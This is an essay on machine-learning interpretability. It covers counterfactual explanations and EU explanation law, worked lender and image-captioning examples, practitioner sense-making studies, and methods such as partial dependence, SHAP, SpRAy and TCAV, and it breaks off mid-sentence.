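Control means debugging and finding errors. *Goals of Interpretability*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's online textbook, counts it as part of improvement. This makes sense, because finding an error, such as the heart rates stored as zero, also shows how to improve the model. Improvement can also come from building on what already works. In a competition to predict water supply, Molnar found that snow in the surrounding mountains was the most important feature. He tried other sources of snow data, and the model's performance improved.

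In discovery, the model is a means of learning about the world. In Molnar's example, researchers predicted the almond yields of orchards and then extracted how fertiliser and other features affected the predicted yield. Drawing conclusions about the world from the model is the risky part, as the asthma pattern shows.

Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) distinguish two terms in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*. Interpretability concerns how a model turns inputs into outputs, and explainability concerns how what it does connects to existing knowledge of the subject. A discovery needs plenty of both. On these definitions, the researchers could interpret the asthma pattern on their own but needed doctors to explain it. The paper also discusses fast models that replace slow physics simulations. These models can remain black boxes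 as long as they reproduce the simulation's results and scientists know where they stop being reliable. So a person can know a model's behaviour well enough for some purposes while knowing little about its inner workings.

Control, improvement and discovery all require sense-making, because each depends on beliefs about how a model behaves beyond one case. The remaining purpose, justification, can apply to a whole model as well as a single prediction, and Molnar writes about justifying whole models. A company seeking approval for a medical device, for example, has to show regulators that the model inside it works as intended, and reasons for one patient's result would not show that.

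The purpose of an explanation also affects how much of the model it can leave out. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, defends giving intelligible explanations even when they are incomplete, and sometimes when they are not fully realistic, arguing that they are often enough for judging a decision. That may be right for someone who wants to know whether a refusal was reasonable. It is much less convincing for a developer, because the omitted part may determine what the model does with the next input.

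### Counterfactuals and the duty to explain

In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed a form of justification that has become very influential, the counterfactual explanation. It describes a small change to the inputs that would have changed the output, such as "with an income of 40 you would have received the loan". In its simplest form, the method solves

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y'$$

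where $x$ is the applicant's actual data, $x'$ is the altered data, $y'$ is the output the applicant wanted, and $d$ measures how far apart the two sets of data are. Wachter and her co-authors wanted to help people understand a decision, contest it, or change their situation to get a better result next time. A company can do all this without publishing its model.

Someone still has to choose $d$, because the method does not determine whether earning 5,000 more is a bigger change than staying in a job for another year. A refused applicant usually has several true counterfactuals, and the lender decides which to send.

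Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person subject to an automated decision has a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled on what this means in February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, had automatically rated the customer's credit standing as insufficient. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision.

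The judgment requires the company to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied", as quoted by the data protection blog datenschutz notizen. The customer must be able to understand which personal data went into the decision, as the Maltese data protection regulator, IDPC, reports, but the company does not have to disclose its algorithm. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* notes that proceedings can be held in private where trade secrets are at stake. The Court also suggested that a company might give a counterfactual explanation, which describes how far a change in the customer's data would have changed the result.

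The words "actually applied" exclude a reason that merely sounds good. The ruling requires an account of how the result came about, but leaves open whether the result was correct. That account concerns one person's data, so the customer learns nothing directly about how the company treats anyone else. Tajouri and colleagues also point out that these GDPR rules cover only fully automated decisions, which are fairly rare.

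Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets people ask an organisation to explain the main elements of a decision and the role an AI system played in it. It covers decisions that the organisation makes using the output of certain high-risk systems, including credit scoring, even if a human makes the final decision. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

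Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that amendments had moved the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the main duties, so the delay does not clearly extend to it. But Article 86 covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, so someone who relies on it before December 2027 may face an argument about whether it applies yet.

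### A lender with two thresholds

A true justification can leave someone with a false idea of the model. Suppose a lender approves anyone with an income of at least 40 (in thousands a year), except in postcode A, where 25 is enough. The lender writes to each refused applicant to tell them what income would have been enough. For simplicity, incomes are always 20, 30 or 50, and the six combinations of income and location (postcode A or elsewhere) are equally common.

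| Income | Postcode A | Postcode B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Refused: "25 would have been enough" | Refused: "40 would have been enough" |
| 30 | Approved | Refused: "40 would have been enough" |
| 50 | Approved | Approved |

Ana lives in B and earns 30. The lender correctly told her in a letter that 40 would have been enough. This gives her something to aim for, but she will reasonably assume that everybody needs 40. Comparing letters with her neighbour Ben, who earns 20, will not correct this assumption, and neither would any number of other letters from B. Carla lives in A and also earns 20, but the lender told her that 25 would have been enough. Her letter alone would show Ana that the lender cannot be using a single income threshold.

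The model has only two inputs, so the difference must come from the postcode. In a real credit model, Ben and Carla would differ in dozens of other ways, and their letters would show only that something besides income matters. An analyst with access to the model can test the postcode's effect by holding income at 30 and changing only the postcode. Even then, the analyst has to try postcode C to find out what the model does there.

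The letters also leave out the people whom the rule helps. An applicant in A with an income of 30 receives a loan and has no reason to ask why. The lender approves two-thirds of applicants in A and one-third in B, and nobody could work out these rates from refusal letters alone. An article in Communications of the ACM makes the same point about real programs that assess creditworthiness, where discrimination may emerge only in aggregate performance.

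Part of the problem is that each letter describes only one person, but even an explanation of Ana's case alone could have mentioned her postcode. Another true counterfactual is that her income of 30 would have been enough in postcode A. SHAP, which divides credit among the inputs, would also have included her postcode. The average approval rate is 50% and Ana's is 0%, so there are 50 points to divide. If her income is revealed first, the rate stays at 50%, because half the people who earn 30 get a loan. Revealing her postcode then lowers it by 50 points. In the other order, her postcode lowers the rate by about 17 points, to 33%, and her income lowers it by the remaining 33. Averaging the two orders gives about −17 for income and −33 for postcode. By this measure, Ana's postcode counted against her twice as much as her income, which was the only reason given in her letter.

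A letter with these scores would have shown Ana that her postcode mattered. She still would not have known the threshold in A, or that there were only two thresholds. But she missed much of the explanation because the lender chose to write about income. If the decision was fully automated, that choice might be unlawful under the Court's ruling, since she has to be able to understand which of her data the lender used.

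Tajouri and colleagues describe a worse case, in which a company automatically rejects job applicants from outside an affluent neighbourhood. The company explains that it likes to hire locally to support the community. This reason sounds responsible but may hide a wish to exclude people from poorer or more ethnically diverse areas. The lender's letter doesn't offer Ana a reason like this to hide the real one, but she is about as badly informed.

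The example supports the claim that the two goals are distinct. Ana knows a true reason why she was refused but has a wrong idea of the model. A developer who has read the rule can predict every decision but may still be unable to justify refusing Ana while approving someone in A with the same income. But the support is weaker than it first seems, because a fuller letter would have given Ana part of what the developer knows.

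### How far one goal serves the other

People build global understanding of a model from local explanations, as the comparison between Ben and Carla illustrates. Ribeiro and colleagues rely on this when they suggest selecting several explained predictions to help people judge a whole model. This is an obvious objection to the distinction between understanding a model and justifying a prediction, but local explanations are not enough on their own. Somebody has to choose which cases to compare, think of a rule that would account for them, and check the rule on a case they have not seen. The letters from B show what happens when the cases are not well chosen.

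One method can also serve both goals. The developer could run the search that produced Ana's letter on a thousand made-up applicants to map the thresholds in every postcode. In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018) compare the simplified models that researchers offer as explanations to a "do it yourself kit", which a practitioner can use to answer their own what-if questions. Ana can't use her letter to answer further questions.

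Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, describes this with terms from research on knowledge management. Sense-reading is an analyst's interpretation of evidence about a model, and sense-giving is selecting and presenting an account for someone else, who then has to interpret it. The framework is conceptual, and Zhong does not test whether anyone understands the resulting explanations. It fits the lender well, though, because the developer can choose what to look at, while Ana sees what someone else chose for her. The same technique can supply the evidence for both sense-reading and sense-giving, so the distinction between the goals is of little use for sorting methods, and knowing that a team uses SHAP or counterfactuals reveals little about what the team wants to know.

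A deeper objection is that a sound justification may require understanding the model. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas argue that calls for explanation confuse two problems. When a model is inscrutable, people need a sensible description of its rules, and when it is nonintuitive, they need to know why the rules are what they are.

The lender's model is easy to understand because its whole rule fits in a sentence. But the rule doesn't include a reason why an income of 30 should be enough in A and not in B. Borrowers in A may really have repaid more often, perhaps because the lender used to offer them better terms, or someone may have entered their repayments wrongly. To defend refusing Ana, the lender has to find out which of these is true. That investigation is sense-making, and it involves examining the data and the people who collected it as well as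 the model.

Yeung and Weller similarly write that legal justifications typically require explanations, meaning reasons that answer "why did you decide that?" A public authority that cannot give such reasons will have trouble showing that its decision was lawful.

In reply, the lender could defend its model by its record, if the model predicts defaults accurately and its benefits and harms are distributed fairly across groups. People accept many medicines on similar grounds without knowing how they work. I think this shows that a justification doesn't always require knowledge of a model's inner workings.

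Properly justifying a prediction still requires knowing a good deal about how the model behaves. To show that the harms fall fairly, the lender has to compare its decisions across postcodes, which would expose the two thresholds. But this knowledge is not enough to justify a refusal, because a developer can know everything about the rule and still be unable to defend it.

### Two different tests

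The distinction between understanding a model and justifying a prediction therefore lies in how to check whether an explanation has worked. It does not sort methods into two groups or divide practitioners from everyone else, and a good justification often draws on an understanding of the model.

Checking Ana's letter requires looking at her case to see whether the stated reason is true, whether it leaves out data that counted against her, and whether she could use it to contest the refusal. Testing whether a person understands the model requires asking them to predict the lender's decisions on new applicants. A person who had read only Ana's letter would wrongly expect the lender to refuse an applicant in A who earns 30.

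This affects how to read experiments on explanation. Participants in Biran and McKeown's study were more satisfied when they saw a chart and a text, and they chose slightly better shares. A bank could reasonably take that as a reason to write to its customers in this style, but its developers would be wrong to conclude that the same charts and texts would show them what their model had learned.

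## How practitioners move from surprise to a tested belief

A developer who understands the lender's model can predict its decisions on new applicants. Most models are too complicated for anyone to learn to do this by reading the rule. In *What Did My AI Learn?*, Cabrera, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) tried to describe how data scientists learn to do it in practice. They argued that many tools existed for analysing models but no general theory explained how people make sense of what a model has learned, so they derived a framework from research on sense-making.

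The framework has four stages, which *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023) summarises as surprise, schemas, hypotheses and assessment. A data scientist notices an output she did not expect, groups it with similar ones, proposes a general claim about the model, and checks the claim. This is close to the loops that Pirolli and Card described for intelligence analysts. But an analyst usually has to work with evidence other people have collected, whereas a data scientist can test her claim by experiment, running the model again on any input she can find or make.

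A later paper, *Set Visualizations for Comparing and Evaluating Machine Learning Models* (2025), starts the process with collecting instances and outputs rather than with surprise. An instance is a single input, such as a photograph. A team can collect many outputs without finding any of them odd, or be surprised by a customer's complaint without having collected anything.

### Men in kitchens

Suppose a data scientist has to choose between two models that write captions for photographs. She reads Model A's captions for 40 photographs, each showing one person. Three captions describe a man as a woman, and all three men are in kitchens. Only ten of the 40 photographs show kitchens, so the pattern catches her attention.

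She now needs a schema, and several fit the photographs. Two of the three men have their backs to the camera, one picture is poorly lit, and all three men are wearing aprons, though she doesn't notice the aprons. She settles on kitchens and pulls every kitchen photograph from the company's test set, which gives her 80 women and 20 men. A model that wrote "woman" under every one of these photographs would be right about 80 people. Model A is right about 92, and the eight people it gets wrong are all men.

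Her first hypothesis is that Model A calls anyone in a kitchen a woman. This is wrong, because the model described 12 of the 20 men correctly. She replaces it with a weaker claim, that Model A is more likely to call a man a woman if he is in a kitchen. To test this, she needs to compare men in kitchens with men elsewhere, because the model could also have made the eight errors if it were simply bad at recognising men.

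She also needs new photographs, since the old ones gave her the idea. If the three original errors had fallen at random among the 40 photographs, the chance that all three would be in the ten kitchen photographs would have been 1.2%. But she would have been just as struck if all three had shown beards or dogs. If there are 20 such features, each present in ten photographs and unrelated to the others, the chance that all three errors share at least one of them is about one in five.

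So she collects 400 photographs that she has not used before and counts how often Model A's caption says "woman".

| New photographs | Caption says "woman" |
|---|---|
| 100 men in kitchens | 38 |
| 100 men in offices | 4 |
| 100 women in kitchens | 98 |
| 100 women in offices | 91 |

The important comparison is between the two groups of men. With a standard 95% margin of error, the difference is

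$$0.38 - 0.04 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.38 \times 0.62}{100} + \frac{0.04 \times 0.96}{100}} = 0.34 \pm 0.10$$

or somewhere between 24 and 44 percentage points. If Model A had also called about 38 of the office workers women, her hypothesis would have been wrong, because the model would have had trouble with men everywhere. If both numbers had been around 4, the three odd captions would have been a coincidence. She should write down both of these results before running the test. Otherwise it is easy to decide afterwards that, say, 12 against 8 was roughly what she meant.

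### A hypothesis that passes and is still wrong

She still has to choose a model, so she runs Model B on the same 100 men in kitchens. To compare the models, she can use the method in *Set Visualizations for Comparing and Evaluating Machine Learning Models*, which runs several models on the same inputs and automatically groups the inputs by which models gave matching predictions. The user then looks for hypotheses in how the groups relate and assesses them by examining the inputs' attributes.

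Model B misclassifies nine of the men as women. Model A also misclassified six of these nine, which leaves 32 errors that only Model A makes. When the data scientist looks at those 32 photographs together, she finally notices that 27 of the men are wearing aprons. She then counts the aprons in all 100 photographs.

| Men in kitchens | Number | Model A's caption says "woman" |
|---|---|---|
| With an apron | 40 | 30 |
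| Without an apron | 60 | 8 |

The better hypothesis is now that Model A responds to aprons, but she formed it from these photographs, so it needs testing on new ones too. She finds photographs of 50 men wearing aprons in workshops and shops, and Model A labels 36 of them as women. Of 50 new men in kitchens without aprons, it labels six as women. Kitchens may still have a small effect, since 6 in 50 is more than 4 in 100, but aprons explain most of what she saw.

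The kitchen hypothesis passed a fair test that could have refuted it, but it was still wrong about the cause. Kitchens predicted the errors only because most of the aprons were there. Acting on the hypothesis by retraining Model A on more pictures of men in kitchens would do little if few of the men wore aprons, and the workshop captions would stay wrong. The model probably learned a shortcut because aprons appeared mostly on women in the training photographs, but she would have to look at those photographs to know.

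She should also be careful about concluding that Model B is better, because every photograph she has tested came from an oddity in Model A. Model B might do badly on street scenes, which she hasn't tested.

### Ten data scientists and a captioning tool

Cabrera and colleagues used their framework to design AIFinnity, a system for analysing models that work with images and text. They asked 10 data scientists to choose an image-captioning model with it, saying what they were thinking as they worked. The researchers concluded that AIFinnity's workflow reflected the participants' mental processes and helped them discover and validate a variety of model behaviours.

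Thinking aloud is a good way to study this because it records people's reasoning before they know the outcome. But all ten participants used a tool built around the framework, and people tend to follow the workflow their software gives them. The match between the tool and their thinking is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. The evidence would be more convincing if people with only a notebook and a folder of images had gone through the same stages unprompted.

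Validating a behaviour can mean different things. The data scientist validated her claim about kitchens, but a harder test would ask participants to predict captions for photographs they had not seen.

Cabrera and colleagues also showed that existing analysis tools fit into their framework, which makes the framework useful for seeing which part of the work a tool leaves out. The fit is less useful as evidence that the framework is true, because almost any tool that helps people look at examples will fit somewhere.

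Better support comes from practitioners' own problems. Cabrera, Fu and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 practitioners about the difficulties of behavioural evaluation, which means checking a model's outputs for specific types of input. Their starting point in *Zeno* was that models with high accuracy on test data can still fail systematically, as Model A does with its 92%. *Zeno* describes the work as discovering real-world patterns and then validating systematic failures, which are roughly the two halves of the earlier framework. The resulting tool combines a Python programming interface with an interactive display, which makes sense if some groups of inputs are easier to define in code and others to spot by eye.

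### What practitioners say they do

The most detailed field evidence comes from Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*. They interviewed 22 people at 20 companies, for 52 minutes on average. The interviewees worked in fields such as banking, healthcare, transport and social media, and 17 were data scientists or machine-learning engineers. The questions were about interpretability, but many of the answers describe sense-making.

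In these accounts, the work starts before the model is built. One data scientist in finance began each project by asking the client what they thought drove the outcome, then went through the available variables with them. In heavily regulated industries, some data scientists write a "model white paper" with the auditors, explaining what each feature means and why using it does not risk breaking the law. These teams have already agreed on many of the groupings and expectations that make an output look odd before the model produces one.

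Practitioners' accounts of what they do once a model exists look much more like the four stages. Hong and colleagues found that people examine a model by focusing on instances, on features or on whole models, and usually combine these. Those who focus on instances build test cases where everybody knows what the model should do, and look for edge cases where it might go wrong. Those who focus on features often rank them by importance. One consultant said that the strongest features were usually banal and that the interesting ones started around the fifth or sixth.

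Teams rarely have only one model, so they also compare whole models that differ in data, features or settings, often including an old model that is still in use. Many interviewees considered these comparisons essential, yet there seemed to be no established method or common set of tools for them. Comparison was useful in the captioning example, where the role of the aprons became obvious only next to a model that mostly ignored them.

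After release, it is harder to tell whether a surprising output comes from the model or from the software around it. One lead data scientist described asking a colleague to check a model's parameters before it went into a larger system, and being told to use the ones from last time. When something later went wrong, he could not tell which was at fault, and finding out was "the grueling part". Model A's captions could have a similar problem. If the company's software crops photographs before the model receives them, the data scientist may be studying the effects of the cropping rather than the model's own behavior.

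In Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews, questions about models kept coming up from development to deployment, which also suggests that one pass through the stages is not enough. But the researchers were studying people who explain a system to others, and an explainer may return to a question because the listener is new rather than because anyone's beliefs have changed.

### Which side is wrong

Surprise is a mismatch between an output and an expectation, and either one can be wrong. In the captioning example, anyone can find out which by looking at the photograph. This is much harder for a lender, who may wait years to learn whether an applicant would have repaid.

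In one example from Hong and colleagues, a head of machine learning described a model that used applicants' college grades and law-school admission test scores. Her team could add a constraint guaranteeing that a higher grade or score never hurts the applicant. Users found this reassuring because it matched what they already believed. But if the constraint makes the model much less accurate, the belief itself may be wrong, and she said there were no very good tools for finding out why.

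Another interviewee called it "superstition" when his clients were sure of something that turned out to be false. At the start, he made a point of finding out what they expected. Most of it was true, but some was folk wisdom. A data scientist who treats every result that contradicts a client's expectations as a defect will train the folk wisdom into the model.

In one healthcare organisation, a person always reads the case before seeing the computer's recommendation, so that the machine cannot bias the first reading. Kaur and colleagues' claim about retrospection would support this arrangement. It also preserves any disagreement between the doctor and the computer as evidence to investigate, which might be lost if the doctor saw the recommendation first.

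The framework covers little of this. It moves from surprise to grouping as if the model were what needs explaining, but sometimes the data scientist should respond to a surprise by correcting her own expectations.

### Builders and breakers

Whether anyone is surprised depends partly on who is looking at the model. Hong and colleagues divide the people around a model into builders, breakers and consumers. Builders design, develop and test it. Breakers, who include domain experts, product managers and auditors, know what the model ought to do without necessarily knowing much about machine learning. Consumers, such as doctors reading a risk score, use its output. One person can have more than one role.

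The doctors who explained the asthma rule were breakers. An interviewee who works on hospital models told Hong and colleagues that talking to people in other roles sometimes revealed badly coded features and sometimes a pattern nobody had thought of.

These conversations are slow. A physician who builds models described meetings every three weeks in which people suggest improvements and the team tries again, "over, and over, and over again". Builders also struggled to tell what other people didn't know. Hong and colleagues conclude that teams organise their work around interpretability but rarely treat it as finished.

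Their interviewees gave three kinds of reason for doing it: to check and improve a model, to help people make decisions or learn from the data, and to gain confidence in the model and win other people's trust. Many said that persuading others often came first. This fits poorly with the framework, in which the process ends with a tested belief. A data scientist who has tested her belief may spend the next month convincing a compliance department, which may be persuaded by different evidence than she was.

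### Do the stages describe real work?

People often skip the surprise stage. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* reports that participants in an auditing study who received a list of topics at the start spent little time on this stage. Auditors also skip it when they run routine checks, such as testing every lending model for differences between postcodes because the last three models had them.

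The design of GAMut also suggests that an inquiry can begin without surprise. Hohman, Head and colleagues (2019), in *Gamut*, built this interactive display for generalized additive models as a design probe, a working tool that researchers use to learn how people approach a task. They had first asked four senior researchers and five practitioners what they would ask a model in a perfect world. People who can answer that already have something to investigate. A data scientist may want to know how predicted risk changes after age 80 before she has seen anything strange about it. If the curve turns out to be ordinary, she has still learned something about the model.

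Other people start by playing with the model. Wolf (2021), in *Towards “Explorable” AI*, studied machine-learning developers as they used the interface of a new adversarial AI method, and proposed "explorability" as a metaphor for designing interactive systems. A user-experience researcher interviewed by Hong and colleagues similarly valued being able to perturb a model and ask what it would do in some scenario. In the framework, changing an input is a way to assess a hypothesis, but someone who is exploring changes inputs first and forms a hypothesis from the results.

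*Iceberg Sensemaking*, by Berret and Munzner, raises a more basic problem with the order. Pirolli and Card put schemas partway through the process, after people have gathered some evidence. Berret and Munzner treat them as present from the beginning and throughout. They describe data as the visible tip of the schemas beneath it. Some of these schemas are explicit, such as a dataset's documentation, and others are tacit assumptions about how people made the data and what it means.

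They are right about the captioning example. Somebody had already sorted the people in the photographs into men and women, just as somebody had already classified heart rates as "normal". The data scientist couldn't tell from her experiment if the sorting was wrong, and a person whom the labellers misjudged would appear in her table as one of Model A's mistakes.

The stages are still useful, because their order was never the most valuable thing about them. Whether the idea about kitchens came from an odd caption, a checklist or a newspaper article about biased software makes little difference. Skipping the assessment matters much more, because it leaves the data scientist with only a plausible explanation of three photographs. The framework therefore works better as a list of what a well-supported belief needs than as a description of how people work.

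The field evidence is also a limited check on the framework. Interviewees describe their work from memory, and Weick would expect them to give it a meaning it lacked at the time. Hong and colleagues interviewed industry contacts and people those contacts suggested, most of whom had technical backgrounds, so the accounts of auditors and doctors come largely from data scientists' memories. The researchers suggest that later studies observe people at work. Their interviews are good evidence that the work starts earlier and involves more people than the framework implies, but they don't show how often practitioners run a test that could prove them wrong. The think-aloud study comes closer to showing this, but its participants used an assigned tool on an assigned task. Neither study followed a practitioner from an odd output to a decision during an ordinary working week.

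### When the work is shared

The framework describes changes in one person's mental model, but in a company a different person may carry out each of the four stages. Suppose a customer-support worker notices the odd captions and a data scientist groups them. An engineer then runs the test on men in kitchens and offices, and a product manager reads the result and switches off captions for kitchen photographs. A week later, the engineer discovers that aprons are causing the errors. By then the product manager is working on something else, so captions for workshop photographs, where people also wear aprons, stay wrong.

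Everyone in this example did their part reasonably well, yet the company is still acting on a belief that one of its engineers knows is mistaken. An account built around one analyst cannot explain this failure, because a single analyst would have updated her belief when she saw the aprons.

Trust can make people less likely to test their beliefs about a model. Some of Hong and colleagues' interviewees implied that including an explanation with a model reassures people, whatever the explanation contains, because it looks like due diligence. The user-experience researcher worried that when enough colleagues seem confident, people build on each other's assumptions without checking them. An organisation can in this way become very sure of something that nobody there has tested.

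A data scientist in finance saw his team win the confidence of the internal auditors over time. The auditors then gave the team more freedom in choosing models and required less monitoring. This is sensible for a bank if the confidence rests on the team's record, but it also means that fewer breakers are looking for problems like the asthma rule.

Sharing the work also has advantages. If the support worker had once run a hardware shop, she might have thought of aprons on the first day. Hong and colleagues would like tools that let domain experts comment on a model's results when it suits them, since getting everyone into a meeting is hard. They also want tools that help people state what they expect, see where the model departs from it, find evidence about whether the person or the model is right, and then fix the model. That sequence resembles the four stages, except that people start by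 writing down what they expect. Writing it down would help a team more than a lone analyst, because colleagues can disagree with an expectation only if they know what it is.

The product manager could also have received a better message. "Model A has a problem with kitchens" gives her nothing to check. If the message had been "Model A called 38 of 100 men in kitchens women, compared with 4 of 100 in offices, and we don't know why," she would have had figures to check and known that the cause was still unknown.

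### Teams working with language models

Software teams need to understand a model's outputs, the code libraries they use, the pre-trained models they build on, and how the finished service relates to the business problem. *Closing the Gaps on Inscrutability* (Rinta-Kahila et al., 2025), a case study of explainability inside an organisation, similarly starts from the point that building accurate models takes more than data scientists' technical work.

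Much of the field evidence predates the spread of large language models into ordinary products. Hong and colleagues published in May 2020, and their interviewees mostly discussed tasks such as credit scoring, predicting hospital deaths or recognising objects in images. Some of their findings probably carry over, since a team that builds a customer-service assistant still needs people who know what a good answer looks like. But much of the early work they describe was choosing features with domain experts, and a team that sends text to another company's language model has no list of features to discuss.

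Long answers are also harder to group. Model A's captions can be sorted by whether they contain the word "woman", but two long answers to the same question may differ in dozens of ways, most of which won't matter. *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale* (2024) addresses this problem with an interface for exploring a large collection of outputs on one page. The interface marks features such as exact matches and words that appear in only one output. One view arranges the outputs in a grid with highlights, and another interleaves them and greys out the repeated parts. The interface is meant to let people reason about more outputs at once, for example when comparing models.

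Such an interface helps with the early stages. If 300 answers begin with the same apology, greying it out makes the three that don't much easier to find. The user still has to work out what those three have in common and test that idea on new questions.

A further problem with language models is that the provider may replace the model. Suppose a team shows in March that its assistant gives wrong refund advice to customers who write in Spanish, and adds an instruction that fixes it. If the provider releases a new version in June, the team no longer knows whether the fault is still there or whether the instruction now causes a different one. The easiest protection is to keep the questions from the March test and run them again, because a team that kept only its conclusion would have to start over.

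## Which explanations show what a model has learned

The data scientist in the captioning example discovered the apron problem by sorting photographs and counting errors. An explanation method might have helped her find it sooner, but only if it suited her question. A curve for one feature doesn't help someone who hasn't thought of that feature, and a ranking of features won't show that a model handles two groups of photographs differently.

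### How does the output change with this feature?

In a GAM, the explanation is part of the model. The pneumonia model's age curve is exact because the model uses age only through that curve and any terms that combine age with other features.

For other models, practitioners often use a partial dependence plot, which the statistician Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001 and which is still standard in machine-learning software. To find the height of the plot at an income of 30, they set everybody's income in the data to 30, leave the other features alone, run the model on the altered records and average the outputs. Repeating this for other incomes gives the curve. For a feature $j$ and a value $v$,

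$$\text{PD}_j(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(v,\, x_{i,-j})$$

where $n$ is the number of people and $x_{i,-j}$ stands for all of person $i$'s features except $j$.

The lender with two thresholds, 25 in postcode A and 40 elsewhere, shows what can go wrong.

| Income set to | Approved in postcode A | Approved in postcode B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
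| 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The lender approves every applicant with an income of 30 in A and none in B, but a plot of the last column suggests that each has an even chance of a loan. An individual conditional expectation plot, which draws a separate line for each applicant, would show the two groups. A GAM without combined terms doesn't have this problem, because averaging over its other features only adds a constant. Its partial dependence plot in log-odds therefore has the same shape as the model's own curve.

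Partial dependence can also rely on impossible combinations of feature values. If age and years in a job are both features, the calculation will include 20-year-olds who have worked for 30 years, and the model's output for them may be nonsense. Like the heart-rate curve, a partial dependence plot can run through ranges with no data, because a model returns a number for any input.

### What matters overall?

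Nobody can study a separate curve for each of the 4,000 terms in the hospital readmission model, so practitioners often start by ranking the features. They calculate each feature's attribution for every person in the data, then average across people. The ranking depends on whether they keep the plus and minus signs when averaging. Suppose four features affect the predictions for two equally large groups of people as follows.

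| Feature | Effect in group 1 | Effect in group 2 | Mean | Mean absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided | +2 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Uniform | +2 | +2 | 2 | 2 |
| Weak | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Unused | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The divided feature has the same mean effect as the unused one because its positive and negative effects cancel out. The mean absolute value ignores signs, so it is the same for the divided and uniform features, even though the divided feature helps half the people and harms the other half. A practitioner needs both numbers to tell all four features apart.

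The mean SHAP score can be useless. In the lender's model it is exactly zero for both income and postcode, because SHAP measures every score from the average output, and the positive scores balance the negative ones. The mean is always zero when the features are independent. The mean absolute value is 39 percentage points for income and 17 for postcode. An auditor could see from a bar chart of these values that the postcode matters, but not whom it hurts. She could find that out by averaging the signed scores separately for each postcode, which gives +17 points in A and −17 in B.

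The ranking also puts income well ahead, although Ana's postcode counted against her twice as much as her income did. Averaging obscures rare features most. Suppose one pneumonia patient in twenty has asthma and gets an asthma score of −0.40. If the scores average to zero, everyone else gets about +0.02. The mean absolute value is then only 0.04, so the pattern that worried the doctors would be near the bottom of the list.

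Averaging works even worse for pictures. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, examined a neural network that recognises ships. Their heatmaps, a kind of saliency map, showed that the wheelhouse mattered most in some photographs and the sails or the bow in others. The average of the heatmaps showed only that the centre of the image was important, which probably reflects how people photograph ships more than how the network recognises them.

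### Does the model use several strategies?

Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped similar heatmaps instead of averaging them. Their method, spectral relevance analysis or SpRAy, starts with a heatmap for every image. To make one, they take the model's output and pass it backwards through the network, dividing it at each step in proportion to what each unit contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

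Here $R_j$ is the share of the output that has reached unit $j$, and $z_{ij}$ is what unit $i$ contributed to unit $j$. If a unit's share is 6 and it received inputs of 2 and 1, it passes back 4 and 2. The shares that reach the pixels add up to the original output.

SpRAy then shrinks the heatmaps to a common size and groups them by similarity, using spectral clustering. The clustering also produces a series of numbers called eigenvalues, and a sudden jump from one to the next suggests how many well-separated groups there are. A person looks at the groups and decides what each one means.

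The researchers applied SpRAy to an older type of image classifier, which was trained on a public collection of 9,963 photographs and classified horses very accurately. SpRAy found four strategies for recognizing horses. In one group of images, the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another on wooden hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding. In the other two groups, one of portrait-format photographs and one of landscape-format, it relied on a copyright tag in the corner of the picture. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. When the researchers cut the tag out, the classifier's evidence for a horse became much weaker, and when they pasted it onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the classifier changed its answer from car to horse.

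The aeroplane example is a better test of the clustering than the horse example, because the researchers had already noticed the horse tag by looking at individual heatmaps. A neural network accepted only square images, so the software added padding at the borders, and in aeroplane photographs the padding was mostly plain blue. The network had started using the padding to recognise aeroplanes, and changing it strongly affected the network's output. The researchers missed this reliance on the padding when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 categories by hand, and found it only when SpRAy grouped the heatmaps.

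The two copyright groups also show a limitation of SpRAy, which counted one shortcut twice because the tag appeared in different places. Aprons can appear anywhere in a photograph, so SpRAy might likewise scatter the apron errors across several groups. A heatmap also shows only where the evidence is. If the bright area covers a man's chest, someone still has to work out whether the model is responding to the apron, the colour white or the way he is standing.

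SpRAy is now mainly of historical interest, but the problem it addressed remains. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with the 2019 paper, states that people currently screen models for shortcuts with methods that start from a named concept.

### Does it use this concept?

Most of those methods derive from testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) described in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. TCAV lets people ask about concepts, such as "striped", that are not among a model's inputs. The user defines each concept by collecting examples of it.

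To ask whether aprons push the captioning model towards the word "woman", the data scientist would follow these steps:

1. Collect a few dozen photographs that contain aprons and a set of random ones.
2. Run both sets through the model and record the activations, the numbers that one layer of the network passes on to the next.
3. Train a simple linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction that leads from "random" to "apron" is the concept activation vector.
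4. Take new photographs of women, move each one's activations very slightly in the apron direction, and see whether the model's score for "woman" rises or falls.

The TCAV score is the fraction of photographs for which it rises:

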